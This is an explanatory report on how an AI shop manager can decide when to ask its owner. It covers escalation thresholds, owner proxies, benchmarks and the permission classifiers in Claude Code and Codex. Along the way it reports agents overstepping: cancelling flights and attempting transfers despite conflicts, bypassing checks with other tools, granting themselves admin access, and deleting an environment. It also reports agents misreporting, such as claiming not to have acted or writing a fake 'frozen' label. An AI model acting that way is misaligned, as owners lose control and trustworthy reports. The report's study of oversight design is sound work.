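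Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on chosen examples, almost eliminated these errors. Qwen learned to write out the calculation step by step. It read the accuracy from the hint, worked out the error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. It then chose correctly nearly every time, including on film ratings, which the fine-tuning examples had left out.

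When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, the result fell to about 84 percent. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned to estimate the accuracy and made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it was right in only 48 to 68 percent of cases. A few lines of ordinary code could do the same arithmetic, so it is probably more useful for the owner to record how often the manager is right.

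### Noticing that there is something to ask

A threshold helps only if the agent notices that there is a decision to make. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tests whether agents notice, using 300 programming and database tasks from which people had removed or obscured vital information. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The tasks contain 1,131 such gaps: 42 percent are missing facts, 36 percent ambiguous requests and 22 percent contradictions.

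The agent can question a simulated human, which answers only if the question concerns one of the gaps. Many gaps appear only once the agent has started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had only the task description. An owner therefore can't expect a manager to raise all its questions in advance.

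The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, in spring 2026.

| Model | Database, all information given | Database, has to ask | Programming, all information given | Programming, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
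| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These models could do most of the work but didn't get the information they needed. The GPT models seldom noticed that information was missing. Claude noticed more often, but in 45 percent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues also calculate a score called Ask-F1. It combines *recall*, the share of gaps the agent asks about, with *precision*, the share of its questions that concern a real gap:

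Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on database tasks, at 57.5 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on programming tasks, at 41.1 percent.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on databases also helped with programming, which suggests that knowing when to ask is partly a general skill.

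Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33, which is higher than its results in the spring paper would suggest, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Within the ranking, though, the best score is about twice that of Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 has only 9.67. The best agents can now solve most of the tasks that defeated agents in spring. The percentage of tasks solved doesn't measure how many needless questions an agent asked.

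Instructions can make a large difference too, but they don't carry over well between agents. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave commercial coding tools detailed guidance on when to ask. Codex with GPT-5.5 went from solving 7 percent of tasks to 53 percent, with most of the gain coming after they told it that it must ask and would fail if it didn't. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 rose only from 3 to 15 percent, and responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. In the shop, a rule like that might lead the AI to ask about every product page. HiL-Bench is a poor test of that danger because every one of its tasks has something missing.

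### Knowing when not to act

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask in the other. The difference might be a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero.

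Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, which went up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It got 59.5 percent of pairs right, while the average was 45.7 percent. The models did the right thing in 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out, but in only 59.1 percent of those they should have stopped. They were best at recognising that they lacked a necessary tool and worst at dealing with conflicting evidence. The leading models have since improved so much on HiL-Bench that these scores may also be out of date.

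The models were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something, such as sending money or deleting a file, than when it only required a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't have the money.

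In the pairs where the problem appeared during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output. So giving the agent the information isn't always enough. In 2.6 percent of all the trials where an agent should have stopped, it acted and then told the user it hadn't. An owner who read only the agent's message would believe the flight was still booked.

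### Where the threshold fails

For very large and very rare losses, the formula requires a more precise estimate of the chance of error than any manager is likely to have. If an error would cost £100,000 and asking costs £5, the threshold is 99.995 percent, which allows one error in 20,000 decisions. To be reasonably confident that its error rate was that low, the manager would need about 60,000 similar decisions without a mistake. The formula also treats a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing £100,000 as equal to a certain loss of £5, but an owner whose business would not survive the larger loss has good reason to prefer paying the £5.

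The formula also requires the cost of an error, which the manager may not know. If the manager estimates that a wrongly paid refund costs £10 when it actually costs £50, its threshold falls from 90 to 50 percent. For the customer records, the cost might depend on a tax inspection the manager hasn't been told about. The AgentAbstain results give little reason to think that models notice high stakes unprompted.

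A third party can also manipulate the manager's confidence. Suppose a customer sends the manager a forged email in which the owner promises a refund. The manager's estimate of the chance that the owner would approve rises from 60 to 97 percent, so it doesn't ask the owner, who could expose the forgery. Better calibration on honest customers won't prevent this. The manager should give little weight to evidence that the customer could have made up, but a good forgery can be hard to recognise.

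### Rules that ignore confidence

For these reasons, many systems add *categorical rules*, which apply to a whole class of actions however confident the agent is. Friday's mandate has two such rules, one against signing supplier contracts and one against deleting customer records. Both still apply if a forged email makes the manager more confident.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that the usual tests encourage agents to proceed without checking, because an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail scores as well as one that checked. They propose that the software around the model should block an action when a required detail is missing, when the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or when the action is a serious commitment that nobody has explicitly approved. The software then directs the agent to ask, make one limited check, or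 hand the matter over. A policy attached to particular tools defines which actions are serious, so the model doesn't have to judge this from the wording of a request.

In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, these checks blocked between 87.5 and 91 percent of hazardous actions, so roughly one in ten still got through. In scenarios where the agent did have permission, usability was between 75 and 92 percent, meaning the checks interfered with up to a quarter of legitimate work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that designers can adjust this balance between safety and usability.

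A rule that requires the manager to ask is worth its cost for some actions but not others. When the manager is correctly 98 percent sure that a £50 refund is due, paying it without asking costs £1 on average and asking costs £5, so the rule would waste £4 each time. Thirty such refunds would waste £120, and an owner who gets that many routine questions may start approving them unread. Requiring the manager to ask before deleting records is much easier to justify. If it wants to delete records ten times a year, asking costs £50 a year, and the rule recovers that cost if it prevents one £10,000 mistake in 200 years. The calculation changes if the owner can't be reached and waiting does serious harm, as with the supplier's offer.

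Categorical rules also have gaps. A rule against using the delete command doesn't stop an agent from overwriting the same records with blanks. In one AgentAbstain task, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a compulsory check by using a different tool. The owner should therefore write the rule to forbid a result, such as the loss of any customer record, and block every tool that could cause it. The manager can then use thresholds for the remaining decisions, such as the £50 refund.

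## Letting a proxy answer for the owner

To use the threshold for paying the £50 refund, the manager needs an estimate of what the owner would say about it. An owner proxy can supply this estimate. The proxy could be a separate call to a language model or a simple procedure, such as copying what the owner did the last five times. It is easily confused with three other things a manager may consult.

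| Source | What it provides | What the manager may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own opinion | What would be best for the shop | Act, where the mandate leaves the decision to the manager |
| The owner proxy | What the owner would probably answer | Act provisionally, where the mandate allows it |
| A human deputy | A decision on the owner's behalf | Treat it as the owner's, within the deputy's powers |
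| A permission classifier | Whether an action breaks a rule or exceeds the request | Go ahead or stop |

The manager may think the shop should refuse the refund while the proxy predicts that the owner would pay it. When a business partner acting as the owner's deputy agrees to something the owner would have refused, the partner's answer still counts, but a proxy that does the same has made a mistake.

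A general-purpose model with no information about the shop's owner is a weak proxy, because the owner's judgement may differ from the average person's. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared models' decisions about permissions with the votes of a group of users. The models agreed with average human judgement, though different models had different biases.

### A correct prediction is not consent

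A proxy can correctly predict the owner's answer without giving the manager permission to act on it. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, tested 17 open-weight models on making bookings for a simulated user. The user's instructions named two personal details that the agent had to ask about before sharing. In 22 percent of ordinary bookings, the agent sent such a detail without asking. In 97.9 percent of these breaches across the whole test, the service needed the detail and the user would have agreed to share it, but the user had reserved that decision.

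Sometimes the owner hasn't decided yet, so there is no answer to predict. In another version, the user's notes described a preference as undecided and told the agent to ask before booking. Agents asked only 46 percent of the time.

These failures are avoidable. A simple rule-following program asked every required question and no unnecessary ones, and the best model, Gemma-4-31B, broke the consent rule in only 2 percent of bookings. The models that served the user best also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions.

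The manager's authority to act on a proxy's answer therefore has to come from the mandate, as it does for Friday's provisional refunds. The owner hasn't agreed to any particular refund, but has agreed that the manager may act on predictions, some of which may be wrong. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, has a more cautious option in which the agent works out which permissions it needs, then waits for the user to confirm them.

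### The procedure

1. Check that the mandate lets the manager act on a prediction for this kind of decision. If it doesn't, escalate.
2. Check that someone will still be able to undo the action when the owner reviews it.
3. Look for instructions or past decisions of the owner's that bear on the question. If there are none, escalate.
4. Give the proxy the question, the options and that record. It either chooses an option and cites the entries it relied on, or declines to answer.
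5. Check that those entries exist and support the answer. If the proxy declined or the evidence doesn't hold up, escalate.
6. Enter the answer in a ledger as provisional, along with how to undo it and when the owner will review it.
7. Act, and add to the entry whenever more work comes to depend on the answer.
8. Have the owner confirm or reverse the answer at the review. After a reversal, undo the dependent work, starting with the most recent.

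The supplier contract and the deletion of customer records both fail at the first step. For the refund, the owner's advance agreement to accept up to £150 in losses replaces the option of undoing the refund in the second step.

The proxy needs to be able to decline because a model that must fill in a field will often make something up. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the IdeaHorizon Team, describes a platform where AI agents carry out long scientific projects. One of its checks required a numerical threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. On a historical topic with nothing to measure, the model made up a rule that a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. A proxy that must always choose a delivery firm could invent a preference in the same way.

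The manager should also leave its own preferred option out of the question it asks the proxy. Otherwise the proxy may agree with the manager's argument, and the ledger will record that agreement as the owner's likely view.

When the owner reviews the proxy's answers, the manager should probably group related ones into a short plan, because an owner facing 30 separate items might well approve them all without reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see but only 3 percent of requests to approve a single action. These figures don't prove that people read plans more carefully, since plans also give them more to disagree with.

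### Tuesday's parcels as a ledger entry

The manager doesn't need a proxy for the weekend's delivery booking, since the owner has delegated that choice and couldn't reverse it on Monday. A proxy is more useful for Tuesday's parcels. The owner will be back by then and may want to choose the delivery firm, but the warehouse needs to label the 40 parcels on Sunday, and each firm has its own labels. The mandate ranks punctuality ahead of price, but that doesn't settle the choice because the two firms are equally punctual and charge the same this week.

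| Field | Entry P-07 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which firm collects Tuesday's 40 parcels |
| Authority | The mandate lets the manager choose between these two firms |
| Proxy's answer | Firm A |
| Evidence for | The owner chose Firm A in 9 of the last 12 weeks, and a note from March praises it for collecting used packaging |
| Evidence against | The owner chose Firm B in the other 3 weeks, each with over 100 parcels |
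| Status | Provisional since Sunday, 10:00 |
| Dependent work | Van booking, 40 labels |
| How to undo it | Cancel online for free, book Firm B and replace the labels for about £15 |
| Last chance to undo it | Monday, 12:00 |
| Review | Monday, 10:00 |
| Owner's decision | |

Firm A accepts cancellations until Tuesday at 08:00, but Firm B stops taking Tuesday bookings at noon on Monday. The manager has to work to the Monday deadline, because cancelling Firm A after that would leave the parcels with no van. If other work depends on the answer and has an even earlier deadline, the manager has to bring the review forward.

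The evidence against the answer lets the owner see quickly where the proxy might be wrong. Perhaps the owner used Firm B in those three weeks because Firm A had damaged some parcels, and the number of parcels was a coincidence.

The list of dependent work is the hardest part to keep accurate, because other agents create much of that work. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a similar problem with names. An agent had to satisfy twelve conditions. It recorded evidence for each one, but put the question number in front of the condition's name, and then reported that it had fulfilled 11 of the 12. The software matched names exactly, so it counted none, and nobody noticed until a later stage blocked the writing of the paper. The platform now gives agents the exact names before they start. In the shop, the manager can send the code P-07 with every task that relies on Firm A, and the software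 can build the list from those codes.

### When later work depends on a provisional answer

At 10:00 on Sunday, choosing Firm A commits the shop to almost nothing. But the other agents go on working.

| Time on Sunday | Step that relies on Firm A | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Book the van | £0 |
| 11:00 | Label 40 parcels | £15 |
| 14:00 | Ask 40 customers to have used packaging ready for the driver | £120 in vouchers and apologies |
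| 16:00 | Cancel an order for new boxes | £40 for an urgent reorder |

If the proxy has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the expected cost of reversing its answer rises from £1.50 after the labels to £17.50 by the end of the afternoon. An owner who prefers Firm B may keep Firm A on Monday to avoid paying £175, so an answer still marked as provisional can become final in practice.

Separate approvals can add up in the same way. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, warns that a record might show "forty-seven green lights from a user" without showing where they lead. One of Huang's examples is an Amazon coding tool that deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorised that fix.

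The proxy can also base one provisional answer on another. On Sunday evening the manager might ask it about Thursday's parcels, and the proxy might cite the choice of Firm A for Tuesday. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being right when the ones before it are right, all the answers in a chain of three will be right 73 percent of the time, and in a chain of five, 59 percent. The record of the owner's choices also becomes less reliable if the manager counts the proxy's choices as the owner's. If the proxy chooses Firm A for another 12 weeks, the record goes from 9 out of 12 to 21 out of 24, which looks like stronger evidence even though the owner has decided nothing new.

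The manager can limit these chains with a rule:

- Never use one provisional answer as evidence for another.
- Let work depend on a provisional answer only if the owner can still have it undone at the review.
- Add no more work once undoing all of it would cost over £50.

The £50 limit is the £5 cost of asking divided by the 10 percent chance that the proxy is wrong. At that limit, the average loss from a reversal equals the cost of asking. If the proxy were 80 percent sure, the limit would be £25. The proxy may be overconfident, so the owner could also set a fixed limit that applies whatever the calculation gives.

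Under this rule, the van booking and the labels go ahead on Sunday. The messages would raise the cost of undoing everything to £135 and the boxes would raise it to £55, so both wait until Monday at 10:00. The delay does little harm, because the parcels don't leave until Tuesday.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Software already approves many actions that used to need a person's permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automatic check, which treats three kinds of action differently:

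- Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do narrow actions the user has already allowed.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because programmers can review and reverse them.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and starting a subagent.

The classifier is a language model, Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described in March 2026. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes the results of the agent's actions because a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions.

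Anything the agent chose itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a project, and Claude tried to delete some from the shared server. Another asked Claude to cancel a job, and Claude picked the job with the closest name, which might have belonged to somebody else. Auto mode is designed to block both actions. It has also stopped Claude from giving itself full administrative control of a cloud account when the task was to set up read-only access to billing.

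A specific request can override many of the blocks. Anthropic explains in its settings guide that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Users can also list actions that Claude Code must always ask about, and it applies that list before consulting the classifier.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without an interface for asking, it stops.

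Auto mode also checks the instructions that a main agent, such as an AI manager, gives its subagents. In a subagent's conversation, the main agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, so anything in it would appear authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over. It checks the subagent's actions again when the work comes back, but can then only add a warning.

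### How often auto mode is wrong

Error rates vary widely with the kind of action. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic, but *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode from spring 2026. The test's 128 requests made the user's aim clear but left open what the agent could change or how much risk it could take.

| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
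|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of Claude overstepping | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | – |
| Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues | 81% | 32% of harmless actions the classifier saw |
| A dangerous command shown in 1,053 coding sessions | 11% | – |

The 17 percent comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but was wrong about consent. For example, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no version that gained more than it lost.

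The 81 percent has two main causes. More than a third of the actions Ji and colleagues examined were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70 percent of the dangerous actions it did check. Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since then, so the current rate may be lower. Still, an owner's hurried instructions are probably more like these requests than like an explicit order.

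People can catch far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode does. In the last test in the table, paid testers worked through coding sessions in which the researchers had replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent of the same ones. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

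### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

OpenAI released a similar check, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an area where it can read files, edit some of them and run commands without affecting anything outside. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides whether it may. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's own use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

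A high approval rate doesn't show that the reviewer is safe, because almost all the requests may have been harmless. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overstepping. It missed a smaller share than auto mode did in Anthropic's 52 cases, but the cases were different and OpenAI's were artificial. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and it never reviews what Codex does inside the sandbox.

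The two companies disagree about how much a reviewer should see. OpenAI's reviewer gets Codex's visible messages and the results of its actions, and can look things up, so it can find out where the name of a job came from. Anthropic's classifier can't. But that classifier became worse at catching overstepping when Anthropic gave it Claude's messages and the results of Claude's actions.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer decides only on actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, and the sandbox's limits don't change.

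Both checks can determine whether an agent may book a van, but neither is an owner proxy, because neither predicts whether this owner would prefer Firm A. Claude Code explicitly separates permission checks from questions about the owner's preferences. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves the tool Claude uses to ask the user a question, so if Claude asks which firm to use, auto mode leaves the question for the user.

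### Requests that software never approves

The IdeaHorizon platform offers three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent stops for a person at every decision. At the middle level, certain kinds of risk are approved in advance, and at the highest, all of them are. But at every level, the agent still waits for a person to confirm high-risk steps and answer requests for permission. The platform has nevertheless completed a physics study overnight with nobody present. The IdeaHorizon Team hasn't yet compared the platform with others, so it is unclear how much this rule contributes to safety.

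*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations with AI agents, has a similar exception. Its agents ask before submitting any workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. They can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but have to ask before writing elsewhere in the home folder, because some files there control the agents' own permissions.

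In the shop, signing the supplier contract would be a high-risk step, and asking to raise the £150 refund limit would be a request for permission. The proxy shouldn't answer for the owner in either case. If it could approve a higher limit, it could keep widening the mandate that is supposed to constrain it, even if each prediction of what the owner would accept were reasonable.

### Why permission needs its own record

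A language model can falsely write "the owner approved this" without intending to deceive anyone. For example, when the manager summarises its notes to save space, it might shorten "the proxy predicts that the owner would approve Firm A" to "owner approved Firm A". Any agent that reads the summary will then act as though the owner had approved the firm.

*Research-Native by Construction* documents a more deliberate case. An agent tried to freeze a manuscript, which marks it as final, but the software refused because a reviewer had asked for changes. The agent then saved the manuscript again and described it as frozen in a label, which was ordinary text that the agent could write. It noted that it had done this because the software had rejected the real freeze.

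The platform now removes such labels from anything an agent saves, so only the tool that performs a real freeze can add them. Similarly, it refuses to start an experiment unless it finds a frozen plan, even if an agent says one exists. The IdeaHorizon Team reports that instructions alone were the weakest protection, because agents under pressure repeated the rule and then worked around it. Checking afterwards was better but came too late to prevent the action.

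*Faramesh* (2026) proposes a general form of this separation, in which a separate component must explicitly authorise each of the agent's actions before it runs. *AC4A* logs each permission and every time the system uses it to allow or refuse access. Claude Code ignores auto mode settings in a project's own files, because whoever wrote the project could use them to approve their own commands.

The proxy should be able to write "provisional" in the shop's ledger, but not "confirmed". Only the owner's verified account should be able to fill in the field for the owner's decision, and the tools that sign contracts or delete records should check that field themselves.

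Each approval covers one action, so the record must also identify exactly what the owner approved. When a Codex user overrules a refusal, the software records approval for one more attempt at that action only, and the reviewer checks the action again. The IdeaHorizon platform calculates a code for each question from the decision and the choices offered. If the choices change, so does the code, and an old answer no longer matches it.

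## How accurately a proxy predicts the owner

The £50 limit on work that depends on Firm A assumes that the proxy has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Studies of people and models that stand in for someone else suggest that the chance is higher for many kinds of decision, although a shop's refunds are probably easier to predict than most decisions researchers have tested.

### Relatives who decide for patients

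Doctors have a similar problem when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia and has left no instructions about treatment. They usually ask a surrogate, often a spouse or an adult child, for a *substituted judgement*, meaning the choice the patient would make if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors ought to follow that decision. Studies of accuracy can only answer the factual question.

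Because an unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's prediction, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still decide for themselves and ask what treatment they would want. They separately ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time, and did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* breaks that figure down by health condition. Surrogates were right 79 percent of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58 percent of the time about treatment in the case of dementia.

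The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's preferences more accurately after discussing them with the patient. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had done so were clearly more accurate. Surrogates may also be influenced by what they would want for themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.

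A high score can also mean very little when nearly all the decisions are the same. In another study titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, this one on stroke treatment, 200 surrogates predicted whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug, and 96 percent were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been 97.5 percent accurate. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. If the shop's owner approves nearly every refund, a proxy could likewise score well while missing almost all the refusals.

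### Replacing the relative with a formula

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates' predictions with those of a single rule applied to every patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 percent. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than in the full review.

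In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed *patient preference predictor*. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the predictor would use large surveys to relate people's treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion. The main objection, summarised in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, is that a patient's treatment should depend on the patient's own values, not on what similar people tend to want.

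In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded by proposing a language model trained on material from the individual patient. Critics objected that such a model's answers can change with the wording of a question, and that it wouldn't understand the patient's reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues reply that people are sensitive to wording too, and that only experiments can show which predictor is better. They point to an early prototype, built with help from two of the critics, that was right up to 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as human surrogates.

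The objection about values is weaker in the shop, because the owner can agree to a proxy in advance and overrule it on Monday. But accuracy doesn't settle who should decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the prediction, should determine the treatment.

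### Language models that imitate individuals

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to imitate individuals with a language model. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and a model then used each person's transcript to answer survey questions as that person. In the original study, the model matched people's answers 85 percent as often as they repeated their own answers two weeks later, a figure people still quote. A revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds each person's answers to other survey questions, raises this to about 92 percent. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent on the same scale.

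Models that imitate a particular person are often called *digital twins*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 people, who answered 88 of the questions twice. The twins predicted people's answers to these 88 from their answers to the rest. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with those of their twins.

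| Study | Accuracy without personal details | Accuracy with full details | People's agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, revised | 59.3% (most common answer) | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | – | 72% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 73.4% (same model, told nothing about the person) | 74.8% | – |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Park and colleagues count exact matches and the other two give credit for near misses. Random answers score 62.9 percent on the measure Peng and colleagues use. Hundreds of personal answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, and 14 demographic facts alone did about as well. The full details did help the twins rank people, for instance by who was more willing to share an article, but the correlation with the real answers averaged only 0.20.

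Personal details improved predictions much more in the revised study by Park and colleagues than in the one by Peng and colleagues. One reason may be the newer model. Another is that the model predicted survey answers partly from other answers in the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. The advantage disappeared when Park and colleagues moved from opinions to games played for real money. The model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. People who played again two weeks later differed from their own first choices by 0.21. Deciding on refunds is arguably more like those games than like a survey, although the owner's record would contain actual refund decisions.

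### Past decisions or written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 percent of each person's next 13 choices from the earlier choices and 71 percent from the instructions. Two past choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did. Instructions that an AI wrote did about as well as the full set of past choices, so the weakness seems to lie in how people describe their preferences.

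People differed widely around these averages. Past choices worked better for about half of them, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When people had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance. The shop's owner should therefore test both sources instead of guessing which is better.

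A proxy can also give too much weight to what someone says they will do. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 people playing a repeated game with AI agents, in which each side could cooperate or take advantage of the other. Eight language models predicted every move. Seeing the conversation before a move raised their accuracy from 76 to 95 percent when players did what they had said, but cut it from 65 to 17 percent when players didn't. Overall, the models were barely more accurate with the conversation than with the record of past moves alone.

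An owner talking to their own manager mostly lacks the players' reason to bluff. Still, an owner may say in March that the shop should use cheaper delivery, but then keep choosing Firm A. The proxy should weigh that remark against what the owner did afterwards. If the owner instructs the manager to use the cheaper firm, the manager should obey, whatever the proxy predicts.

### When owners help to build the proxy

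An owner who helped build a proxy may trust it too much. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to create agents that would represent them on household energy. Each person filled in a survey, corrected a written description of themselves, and compared the agent's answers with their own in test scenarios. If an answer was badly wrong, Fell updated the description and tried again.

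The participants and their agents then answered new scenarios separately. In the same final survey, 10 of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the agents' answers ranged from almost complete disagreement with their person's to full agreement. The agents expressed strong views more often than the people did, and never chose "neither", which people sometimes did. They did particularly badly on a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, a topic the interviews hadn't covered. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents cited the benefits to the grid.

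Fell thinks the participants trusted the agents because they had mostly seen successes, having corrected the agents until the answers fitted. They had also put effort into the agents, and people tend to accept flattering general descriptions of themselves as accurate. With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study can't establish that taking part caused the trust. It does show that an owner's satisfaction with a proxy is weak evidence of its accuracy.

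People may also change their minds to match the proxy. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people trained an AI proxy to decide whether doctors should try to restart their heart in five medical scenarios. Each person chose before seeing the proxy's recommendation and reasons. Sim and colleagues report agreement in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent), but in nine of those 65, the person had first made the opposite choice and then accepted the proxy's recommendation.

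The proxy matched people's first choices in 56 cases, or 75 percent. Giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53, though nobody could have known those answers beforehand. The nine changes of mind may have been sensible, but they don't count as correct predictions. An owner who wants to test the proxy should therefore write down an answer before reading the proxy's.

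### Learning the owner's rules before the weekend

Many of an owner's preferences are simple rules that nobody has told the manager. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn such rules while the user is still available. The study used 20 simulated users with 284 standing rules in total, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent first helped each user with everyday tasks and could ask questions. Later, with the user offline, it had to make decisions that depended on the rules, such as whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event.

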